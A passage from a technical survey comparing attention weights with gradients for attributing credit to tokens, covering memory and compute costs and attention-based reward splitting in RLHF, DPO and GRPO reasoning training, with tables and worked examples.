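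The backward pass also recomputes the weights in blocks, so taking a gradient doesn't require storing the full attention matrix either. A developer can therefore compute gradients with the fast kernel, but getting full attention maps requires modifying it or going back to the slow implementation. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) counts five matrix multiplications in the backward pass through attention and two in the forward pass.

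### Memory for weights and values

This example uses Qwen3-8B and a text of 8,192 tokens. In Qwen's published configuration, the model has 36 layers with 32 heads each and uses 2 bytes per number. Each layer also has 8 sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide and shared by four heads.

| Stored quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 36 × 32 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 155 GB |
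| Rows of weights for 20 answer tokens | 36 × 32 × 20 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 0.38 GB |
| Cached value vectors | 36 × 8 × 128 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 0.60 GB |

*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists 73,728 cached numbers per token for Qwen3-8B, half of them values, which gives the same 0.60 gigabytes.

Left-to-right masking makes almost half of the weights zero, but storing the rest would still take 77 gigabytes. That is nearly all the memory of the largest A100, a GPU common in this research.

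Explaining an answer requires only the attention rows for the answer's tokens. A developer who saves those tokens' queries during generation can recompute the rows from the cached keys without running the model again. The queries for 20 answer tokens take up about 6 megabytes.

Computing the lengths of the value vectors takes even less work, because it needs only the cache. Computing the length after the output projection takes slightly more, since the four heads that share a value vector each have their own projection. This length can be calculated from $\lVert W_O v \rVert^2 = v^\top (W_O^\top W_O)\, v$, where the matrix in brackets is only 128 by 128 and can be computed once per head, because it stays the same for every text. For Qwen3-8B, this adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic of a forward pass. Value-weighted attention therefore takes little more computation than attention weights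 alone.

### Reading weights from a fused kernel

Many uses of attention need only a summary of the weights, which a modified kernel can compute without storing the attention matrix. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, built such kernels to detect answers that the supplied text doesn't support, and measured the overhead of several kinds of summary.

Summaries of a single row take little extra compute. For example, the share of an answer token's attention that falls on the prompt is a sum over part of the row, which the kernel can update alongside $\ell$. A few weights at known positions, such as the first token, can be computed with one dot product each. With both kinds of summary, an attention layer took 1 to 30 percent longer, depending mainly on the response's share of the text and the head width.

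Column sums, which measure how much attention each token receives, take more computation. Every row has its own denominator, so the kernel can't add up a column until it has finished all the rows that contribute to it, and then it has to compute the dot products a second time. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) derives the same extra step for summed attention weights. In Volodichev and colleagues' tests, including column sums raised the total overhead to between 16 and 87 percent of an attention layer's running time.

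A saliency map or an eviction rule usually requires column sums. H2O needs complete column sums to score a prompt, whereas SnapKV and TOVA use only rows at the end. The rules that performed better in the eviction tests therefore also require less computation.

The overhead is smaller for the whole model than for attention alone, because attention is only part of the model's work. Collecting the statistics for five published detectors from every head of Qwen3-8B, using only the response tokens' rows of the attention matrix, added 16 percent to a forward pass over 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent to one over 35,000. On one text of about 7,200 tokens, including a 785-token response, storing the weights added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes, while the modified kernels added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes.

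Blum and colleagues' kernel returns only the individual weights above a chosen threshold. A token's share of a row can only shrink as the kernel processes more keys, so the kernel can permanently drop any token whose share falls below the threshold. Because each row sums to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 weights per row, however long the text is.

### Running times for attention and gradients

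Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2, their learned combination of attention heads, on Llama-3.1-8B with a single A100. Even when it had to recompute the attention weights from the model's internal vectors, AT2 was more than 2 times faster than a forward pass and 8 times faster than a backward pass. It can be faster than a forward pass because it needs only queries and keys and skips the feed-forward networks.

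AT2 has to be trained once, which takes about 64,000 forward passes, so it saves computation only on large jobs. Fitting a separate linear model to each text takes at least 32 forward passes for similar accuracy, so AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 texts. A gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass per text. At the measured speeds, and with texts of similar length, AT2 would take less total time than the gradient method only after roughly 14,000 texts. That number is lower if a user wants to explain each sentence of an answer separately, because the gradient method needs a backward pass for every sentence, while AT2 can recompute the attention weights once and use them for all the sentences. Averaging the heads requires no training, but it did much worse in the deletion tests.

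The compute a gradient method needs depends mainly on its number of forward and backward passes. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) assigns token credit in reinforcement learning using the gradient of the final answer's probability with respect to the input embeddings, which takes one forward and one backward pass. OAR, a rival method, needs a second forward pass because it also runs the model on a noisy copy of the embeddings. Pala and colleagues considered integrated gradients too compute-intensive to run throughout training.

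*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) introduces MIST, a method that scores the tokens in a model's written reasoning so that the model can be trained to reason more briefly. MIST estimates two effects for each token: how much the correct answer's probability would fall without the token's internal vector, and how much that vector alone would raise the probability if the model had only the question. Measuring either effect directly takes a separate run for every token. MIST approximates both with gradients, which takes two forward and two backward passes however long the reasoning is, and one of the two forward-backward pairs processes only the question. In a test on school mathematics problems, the top half of tokens by approximate score overlapped with the top half by exact score by 81 percent for the first effect and 76 percent for the second.

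| Method | Extra work for one text |
|---|---|
| Value-vector lengths | A small calculation on the cache |
| AT2, after training | Less than half a forward pass |
| Gradient times input, GRAIL | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| OAR | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| MIST | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Ablation of $n$ tokens, one at a time | $n+1$ forward passes |

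Methods that multiply attention by its gradient, such as Grad-SAM, need a backward pass and also the weights that a fused kernel discards.

A score that takes less compute may save little compared with the rest of a project. For one model and dataset, Zhao and colleagues used 0.3 to 1.0 GPU-hours for scoring with MIST, about 13 percent of the total for generating the reasoning, scoring it, training and evaluation. Using attention instead would have saved less than one GPU-hour. They also trained models on reasoning shortened with two attention-based scores. On school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell by 2.4 points with MIST, 35.1 with attention rollout and 45.2 with H2O's score.

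### Why the difference shrinks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a set of prompts and then trains on them. Assigning credit to tokens requires one set of scores per sampled response, and generating the response usually takes much longer than scoring it.

The GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from main memory for every token it generates. Qwen3-8B's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. An A100 reads at most 2 terabytes per second, so one A100 needs at least 8 milliseconds per token, or more than a minute for a response of 8,192 tokens. Responses generated at the same time can share each read of the parameters, but the tokens within each response still have to be generated one after another. A forward pass over a finished response processes all its tokens in parallel and can read each parameter just once.

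*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the computational overhead of FlowTracer, which uses attention weights to assign credit to tokens. After sampling, FlowTracer runs one more forward pass to get the weights from the middle third of the layers.

| Model | Context length | Training step | FlowTracer's scoring | Share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,000 tokens | 71.0 s | 1.57 s | 2.2% |
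| Qwen3-4B | 8,000 tokens | 189.7 s | 8.55 s | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 tokens | 79.0 s | 1.66 s | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 tokens | 275.3 s | 11.04 s | 4.0% |

The share roughly doubles between the two lengths, so the overhead may be larger for models that write much longer reasoning.

A gradient method would take longer, but probably not by enough to determine which method to use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' timings imply that a backward pass takes about four times as long as a forward pass, so running both would take about five times as long as a forward pass alone. Five times FlowTracer's scoring time is about 10 to 23 percent of a training step. Replacing FlowTracer's scores with gradients would therefore lengthen a training step by less than a fifth, even though a gradient takes around ten times as long to compute as AT2's scores for a single text. This is a rough estimate because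 the figures come from different models and hardware, and FlowTracer's time also includes its calculations on the weights.

GPUs used for reinforcement learning also have enough memory to compute gradients, because training already runs a backward pass over every response. Attention maps need memory too. A single layer of Qwen3-8B produces 4.3 gigabytes of attention weights for an 8,192-token text, but a program can manage this by averaging each layer's weights across heads and discarding the originals before moving to the next layer. Lower computing requirements are therefore only a modest reason to prefer attention in reinforcement learning, and the choice depends mostly on which scores improve training more.

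### Models with few or no attention weights

All these calculations assume that every layer uses softmax attention over the whole text, as in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Several newer models use it in only a quarter of their layers. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the other 16 use full attention. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the same three-to-one pattern in Qwen3.5.

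In its simplest form, linear attention drops the softmax and computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big( \sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top \Big)\, q_i$$

The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, so the model can add each new token to it and then discard that token's key and value. The layer never computes a weight for an individual token. Saving the keys would let one recover the coefficients $q_i \cdot k_j$, but these can be negative and don't sum to 1. Gated DeltaNet also fades and overwrites parts of the matrix as it processes tokens, so an early token's coefficient depends on everything that comes after it.

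In such a model, attention weights cover only 16 of the 64 layers in which tokens exchange information. Attention rollout would treat the other 48 layers as if no information moved between positions. The KV cache doesn't cover those 48 layers either, because linear-attention layers keep no value vectors for individual tokens. The full-attention layers are also gated, and the weights don't reflect the gates. Storing the weights takes a quarter of the memory it would take if every layer had them.

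OLMo3, another model family that *ArchSpace* covers, has softmax attention in every layer, but three out of four layers can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The weights in those layers are complete, but they are zero for all earlier tokens. Information from a token 10,000 positions back has to come through a full-attention layer or pass through intermediate positions over at least three restricted layers. A heatmap of any one restricted layer would show neither route.

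Gradients and ablation don't depend on the type of layer, so unlike attention scores, they also work for models without attention weights, such as the Mamba models that Maiorca and colleagues tested.

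## Attention as token credit in training on human preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model, usually a transformer that outputs one number, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The most common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the model. A penalty also helps keep the model close to its starting point.

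The reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If an answer of 200 tokens scores 4, the standard method assigns 4 to the last token and nothing to the other 199, so PPO must learn from many answers which tokens raised the score. Dividing the score among the tokens could speed up training.

### Splitting the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights to divide the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights that the final position gives to each token in the last layer and averages them over the heads. It then rescales them so that the shares $\alpha_t$ of the answer's tokens sum to 1. If the answer has $T$ tokens and a score of $r$, token $t$ receives

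$$r_t = \beta\, \alpha_t\, r + (1-\beta)\, \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, r$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ is 1 for the last token and 0 for the others. The mixing parameter $\beta$ runs from 0, which is the standard method, to 1, which divides the whole score by attention.

Suppose a reward model for positive film reviews gives a score of 4 to "slow but very moving" with a full stop.

| | slow | but | very | moving | . | Total |
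|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Reward, $\beta = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4 |

Because attention weights are never negative, the word "slow" receives a positive reward even though it probably lowered the score. If the score were −4, every token would receive a negative reward, including "moving". Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that attribution methods with signed scores might be more informative, though these methods would need more computation.

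### Whether the best policy stays the same

A policy is a model's rule for choosing the next token. Chan and colleagues argue that a policy that is optimal under ABC is also optimal under the original score, so ABC cannot change what the model should ideally learn. They rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about potential-based shaping. The theorem allows a developer to add a reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called the potential. For a language model, the state is the text so far. Chan and colleagues' potential is the part of the score that the tokens so far have collected:

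$$\Phi(s) = r \sum_{t \in s} \alpha_t$$

This potential isn't a function of the state, because $r$ and $\alpha_t$ depend on the finished answer. After "slow but very", the model might sample "moving" or "dull", so the same three words could have two different potentials. Chan and colleagues treat the continuation as fixed, which is correct if the model always picks its most probable next token, and suggest taking expectations when it samples. But PPO samples, and ABC distributes the score of the sampled answer, not an expected score.

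A simpler argument gives the same conclusion. The shares sum to 1, so

$$\sum_t r_t = \beta r + (1-\beta) r = r$$

Dividing the score among tokens doesn't change the total reward for any finished answer, so the policy with the highest expected total stays the same. This holds even at $\beta = 1$, where Chan and colleagues note that their own proof fails. They also describe a version that adds the divided score to the original one. This doubles every total, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but halves the relative weight of the penalty for drifting.

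This argument doesn't depend on attention. It would apply equally if the credit were split evenly, split at random, or given entirely to an arbitrary word such as "but", so the guarantee is not evidence that attention picks the right tokens.

The argument also covers only the total reward that PPO is meant to maximize, not the updates it makes. PPO credits a token with the rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that the token cannot affect earlier rewards. Under ABC it can, because a new token changes both the final score and the shares of earlier tokens. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the last two tokens receive 75 percent of the score, so choosing "moving" earns 3.0. Suppose another word would lead to a score of only 3.5 but draw 90 percent of the attention to the last two tokens. It would earn 3.15, so PPO would favour it despite the lower total. At $\beta = 0.5$, "moving" earns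 more again, 3.5 against about 3.3. Chan and colleagues did not measure how often such reversals happen. Methods that multiply the policy gradient by attention weights, which are common in training on reasoning tasks, do not have even the guarantee about the total.

### ABC compared with equal shares

Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks and included a baseline that gives every token an equal share of the score. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

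| | ABC | Whole score on the last token | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

Attention made a large difference only on film reviews, where ABC reached the standard method's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, giving each token an equal share of the reward accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out rather than from weighting it by attention. On summaries, the intervals overlap. An AI judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to the standard method's 69 percent of the time, but Chan and colleagues did not include the equal-shares model in that comparison.

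Spreading the reward equally over the tokens was also enough to fix an instability. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, the standard method often found a good policy and then lost it. Every method that spread the reward over the tokens remained stable.

In another variant, the shares came from the attention of the language model being trained, not that of the reward model. On film reviews, this variant did only slightly better than equal shares and about as well as the standard method. ABC's advantage on that task therefore seems to depend on using the reward model's attention.

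Chan and colleagues did not test random shares, a gradient-based split, or a split based only on position. The missing position test matters because Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *SCAR* that ABC tends to concentrate credit near the end of an answer. In their example, much of it went to the final full stop. A rule that favoured late tokens regardless of their content might have worked equally well.

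SCAR uses approximate Shapley values to divide the score. It estimates them by blanking out words, phrases or sentences and scoring what remains with the reward model. AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries to ABC's in 60.3 percent of comparisons, and to the standard method's in 61.2 percent. For dialogue, the figures were 54.9 and 56.3 percent. With about 1,000 comparisons each, the gaps of roughly one point between SCAR's win rates against ABC and the standard method could be due to chance, so these results are not evidence that ABC improved on the standard method. SCAR requires more computation per answer. In single runs on summaries, ABC gained more reward per GPU-hour than SCAR with individual tokens, but less than SCAR with phrases.

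Cao and colleagues also contradict the earlier results for equal shares. In their experiments, equal shares scored 7.73 on film reviews, compared with 6.86 for the standard method, and 6.17 in dialogue, compared with 6.93. Chan and colleagues had found the opposite order on both tasks, even though Cao and colleagues built on their code for both. Part of the reason may be that one study averaged rewards over training while the other measured them on test data afterwards. But if equal shares can be worst in one study and better than the baseline in the other, ABC's lead of 0.11 over them in dialogue is weak evidence for attention.

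### Redistributing the score without attention

A reward model can also show how its score develops over an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the model's output layer at every position and give each token the change in score that it causes:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to and including token $t$. Suppose the score is 0.5 for the prompt alone and −1.0, −0.5, 0.0, 3.8 and 4.0 after the successive tokens of the example review. The tokens' rewards are then −1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.8 and 0.2. "Slow" gets a negative reward and the full stop gets little, unlike under ABC.

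RED's rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Since the model can't change the prompt, the best policy stays the same. RED also meets the condition that ABC's proof does not, because its potential, $R(x, y_{\le t})$, depends only on the text so far. The rewards from any token onwards add up to the final score minus an amount fixed before that token, so PPO ranks the possible next tokens by the final scores they lead to. However, reward models are trained to score complete answers, so their scores halfway through a sentence may be unreliable.

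Li and colleagues compared RED with ABC on question answering and summarization. The table shows average reward scores on test data with PPO. These scores are comparable only within a row.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Standard PPO | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
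| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | −0.10 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |

ABC did worse than standard PPO in every row, and on questions with LLaMA3-8B it did no better than the model before reinforcement learning. It also did worse in both comparisons that used RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4's judgements were less uniform. On LLaMA-7B's summaries, ABC beat the starting model in 60.5 percent of comparisons, while standard PPO beat it in 56.5 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights fail to capture the reward model's true credits and so misguide training. PPO's neglect of earlier rewards could also contribute, but no experiment separates the two explanations.

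They did not test equal shares, purely random shares or gradients, but they did add random noise to RED's rewards, correcting the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the typical variation between tokens, RED did better than standard PPO on the question data. Training can therefore benefit from a rather inaccurate split. However, the test doesn't show that a random split would work, because the noise averages out over many answers and leaves RED's own split.

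### Attention from a judge's verdict

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It compares the probability that the trained model gives each token, $\pi(y_t)$, with the probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, add a weight $a_t$ for each token:

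$$s(y) = c\,|y| \sum_t a_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length, the weights sum to 1 and $c$ is a constant. Training raises $s$ for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If every weight is $1/|y|$, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO, so DPO serves as the equal-weight baseline.

AttentionPO gets the weights by prompting the starting model to act as a judge. The prompt contains both answers without revealing which one people preferred, and the model picks the better one with a single token, "A" or "B". The weights are the last-layer attention from this verdict token to each token of the two answers, averaged over heads. The model may favour an answer because of its position, so Huang and colleagues run the prompt again with the answers swapped and average the two results. They then rescale the weights within each answer. The first token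 is an attention sink that would take 8 to 13 percent of the weight, so they reset its weight to the average. The procedure takes two forward passes per pair of answers.

In the models tested, the highest weights went largely to words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "doesn't". The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks that use an AI judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure win rates against versions of GPT-4, and AlpacaEval's are adjusted for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

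| | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| With attention rollout over all layers | 54.8 | 6.71 | 48.2 |
| With the attention sink left in | 61.1 | 6.93 | 51.6 |
| With importance ratings written by the model | 58.0 | 6.89 | 61.4 |
| With attention from a weaker model | 48.5 | 6.99 | 45.7 |

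AttentionPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but not on Arena-Hard. With a weaker version of LLaMA-3-8B, AttentionPO led on Arena-Hard by 49.7 to 38.5 but was slightly behind on the other two. Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluations three times, but on the same trained models, so the repeats don't measure how much results vary between training runs. They also took the DPO models from earlier work and tuned AttentionPO themselves, which could explain part of the difference.

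The ablations give some evidence that it matters which tokens get the weight. The weaker model that supplied attention for the last row is the same version of LLaMA-3-8B. With its weights, the stronger model scored only about as well as with DPO on AlpacaEval, and well below DPO on Arena-Hard. The stronger model's attention raised the weaker one from 21.6 to 27.0 on AlpacaEval and from 49.7 to 58.2 on Arena-Hard. Uneven weights alone therefore don't explain the gains. These results also show that weights can be useful without describing the computation of the model being trained. But Huang and colleagues did not try random weights or shuffle the same weights among an answer's tokens, which would have tested the choice of tokens directly.

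The importance ratings are an alternative to attention that needs no access to the model's internals. The model divided each answer into phrases and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The ratings did much better than attention on Arena-Hard and somewhat worse elsewhere, but the model produced usable ratings for only about 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs.

Token-weighted DPO has no counterpart to ABC's guarantee, because the weights change both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between their solution and the true optimum, but the bound grows with the largest departure from equal weights. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the top token in a preferred answer typically has about 33 times the average weight. With a weight that large, the bound is uninformative because it far exceeds the largest possible distance,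 even if no token's log-probability moves by more than 0.01.

### Comparisons with gradients

The only gradient-based competitor in these experiments is TI-DPO (*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*), which combines gradient sizes with a fixed weighting that favors certain positions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval and 38.7 on Arena-Hard, hardly better than the starting model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. But they had to adapt TI-DPO to new data, and its training loss differs from AttentionPO's in other ways, so these results are weak evidence about how well gradients work as token weights.

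Using gradients to divide a reward among tokens worked well in training on mathematics. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a reward model that scores each step of a solution. They estimate each token's influence on that score from the gradient, using one forward and one backward pass. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 48.0 percent with a reward for the final answer only, 50.6 percent when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8 percent when influential tokens received extra. Using the sign of the influence as well as its size lowered accuracy to 52.6 percent, although signed scores had done better in deletion tests. Wu and colleagues did not test dividing the reward by attention or at random, and none of the studies by Chan, Cao, Li or Huang and their colleagues compared attention with gradients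 for dividing the same reward.

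## Attention as token credit in reinforcement learning on reasoning

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can train models on such problems without a reward model. The language model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and the program typically awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward still covers the whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, so the problem of dividing credit among the tokens remains. The methods below use attention weights or gradients to choose which tokens get a larger training update, whereas ABC splits the reward itself among the tokens.

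### Uniform credit in GRPO

These methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or close variants of it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, often 8, and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This number, called the advantage, is positive for responses that did better than average and negative for the others. If two of eight responses are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has −0.58. Apart from a rule that limits the size of each change, GRPO then moves the model's parameters in the direction

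$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_i \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_t \gamma_{i,t}\, \hat{A}_i\, \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens. In GRPO the weight $\gamma_{i,t}$ is always 1, so every token in a response gets the same credit. If a response goes wrong after 900 sound tokens, GRPO makes all 900 less likely too.

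*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. But responses to hard problems can be very long. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Uniform credit is noisy, but it isn't systematically unfair. A token that has no effect on the outcome turns up equally often in right and wrong responses, so over many samples its increases and decreases cancel. Better credit would reach the same result with fewer samples. Ideally, each token's credit would be the change it makes to the expected reward:

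$$c_t = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, y_{\le t}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, y_{<t}]$$

To measure this, a developer would have to generate many continuations with and without the token, which takes far too much computation for every token. Zhang argues that this comparison identifies a causal effect if both sets of continuations start from the same state. Zhang treats predicted scores as proxies until someone checks them against such comparisons. Attention weights and gradients are proxies in this sense.

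### Attention to nearby and distant tokens

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) derive token credit from two measures of attention. They first calculate how far back each head attends on average. The 30 percent of heads with the shortest distances form a local group, and the 30 percent with the longest form a global group. They then average the attention weights within each group to get $\bar{A}^{\text{loc}}$ and $\bar{A}^{\text{glob}}$.

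Windowed average attention distance, or WAAD, measures how far back the local heads look from position $t$, counting any distance above $W = 10$ tokens as 10:

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar{A}^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\, \min(t - s,\, W)$$

If a position gives half its attention to the token before it, 0.3 to the one before that, and 0.2 to a token 40 places back, its WAAD is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.1$. Future attention influence, or FAI, is the average attention that token $s$ receives from the global heads at later positions:

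$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar{A}^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

In training, $\mathcal{T}(s)$ covers the positions from 10 to 100 tokens after $s$.

WAAD stays low inside a stock phrase such as "by the way" and jumps at the start of a new phrase, where the model has to draw on earlier text. Li, Dong and colleagues found that next-token predictions were less certain at these peaks. They also found that 53 percent of FAI peaks fell on or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. The researchers describe this as a rhythm in which the model plans a step and then writes an "anchor" token that later reasoning refers back to.

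They also tested whether changing a token with high FAI changes the rest of the response. For 70 school mathematics problems, they replaced tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. They compared the vocabulary of the new and old continuations by Jaccard similarity, the number of content words in both divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 0.534 after replacing high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after replacing low-FAI tokens, and it was lower for the high-FAI tokens in 87 percent of trials. One problem asked how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days. When they changed "how much" to "how long" in the model's opening sentence, the model worked out how many days of yogurt $50 would buy. Changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" had no further effect.

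This test is closer to the ideal measure of credit than most tests of attention, because it changes the model's choice of token and lets the model continue from there. But it measures a change in wording, and a model can reach the same answer in different words. The main comparison also doesn't control for position or for the model's uncertainty. An early token has more text after it to change, and a token the model is uncertain about has more plausible alternatives.

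### Training with WAAD and FAI

For training, Li, Dong and colleagues weight 40 percent of the tokens in each response at 1.5 and the rest at 1. The local rule picks the tokens with the largest change in WAAD from one position to the next, and the global rule picks those with the highest FAI. A coupled rule also starts from the high-FAI tokens, but if the nearby text largely determined one of them, it moves part of that token's extra weight back to the token that began the phrase. The attention weights come from one extra forward pass.

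The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The rounded lengths are the maximum number of tokens per response.

| | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Extra weight on random tokens | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| Global rule (FAI) | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
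| Local rule (WAAD) | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Coupled rule | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

The random row is a better baseline than GRPO, because giving 40 percent of tokens a weight of 1.5 also makes the average update 20 percent larger. Random weights made almost no difference in mathematics. On a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, however, accuracy was 83.9 percent with GRPO, 89.3 percent with random weights and 93.5 percent with the coupled rule, so more than half of the gain over GRPO did not depend on using attention to choose tokens.

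The ranking does seem to matter, since giving the extra weight to the 40 percent of tokens that the coupled rule ranked lowest reduced Qwen3-8B's average to 32.5, almost 7 points below GRPO. But the gain also depended on which heads and layers supplied the attention weights. On Qwen3-4B, the coupled rule scored 36.5 with attention averaged over all heads and 35.1 with attention from layers throughout the network, both below GRPO's 37.1. Plain averaging lost whatever useful information the heads contained, as in the deletion tests with AT2.

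### FlowTracer's attention graph

FlowTracer, the method by Dong and colleagues, credits tokens that carry information from the question to the answer, even if the answer doesn't attend to them directly. It treats each token as a node in a graph. The connection from token $i$ to a later token $k$ has strength $W_{ik}$, which is the attention from $k$ to $i$ averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers.

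Many of these connections lead nowhere, because nothing that affects the answer attends to the token at the end. FlowTracer therefore works backwards from the answer and computes how much of each token's influence can reach it. This quantity, $h$, is 1 for an answer token, and for any other token it is

$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ik}\, h(k)$$

It then rescales the connections so that those leaving each token sum to 1:

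$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Finally, it sends one unit of flow forward from the question, split equally among the question's tokens. The flow that reaches each later token is

$$f(k) = \sum_{i < k} f(i)\, W'_{ik}$$

FlowTracer ranks tokens by throughput, the flow into a token plus the flow out of it. For reasoning tokens the two flows are equal, so ranking by $f$ gives the same order.

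Take a graph with one question token, two reasoning tokens and one answer token, numbered 1 to 4. Token 2 gives 0.5 of its attention to token 1. Token 3 gives 0.2 to token 1 and 0.6 to token 2. The answer gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. Each token gives the rest of its attention to itself, which the graph leaves out. Working backwards:

$$h(3) = 0.5, \qquad h(2) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, \qquad h(1) = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5$$

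After rescaling, token 1 sends 0.4 of its flow to token 2, 0.2 to token 3 and 0.4 directly to the answer. Token 2 sends 0.75 of what it receives to token 3 and 0.25 to the answer.

| | Attention received from later tokens | Reach $h$ | Flow $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5 |

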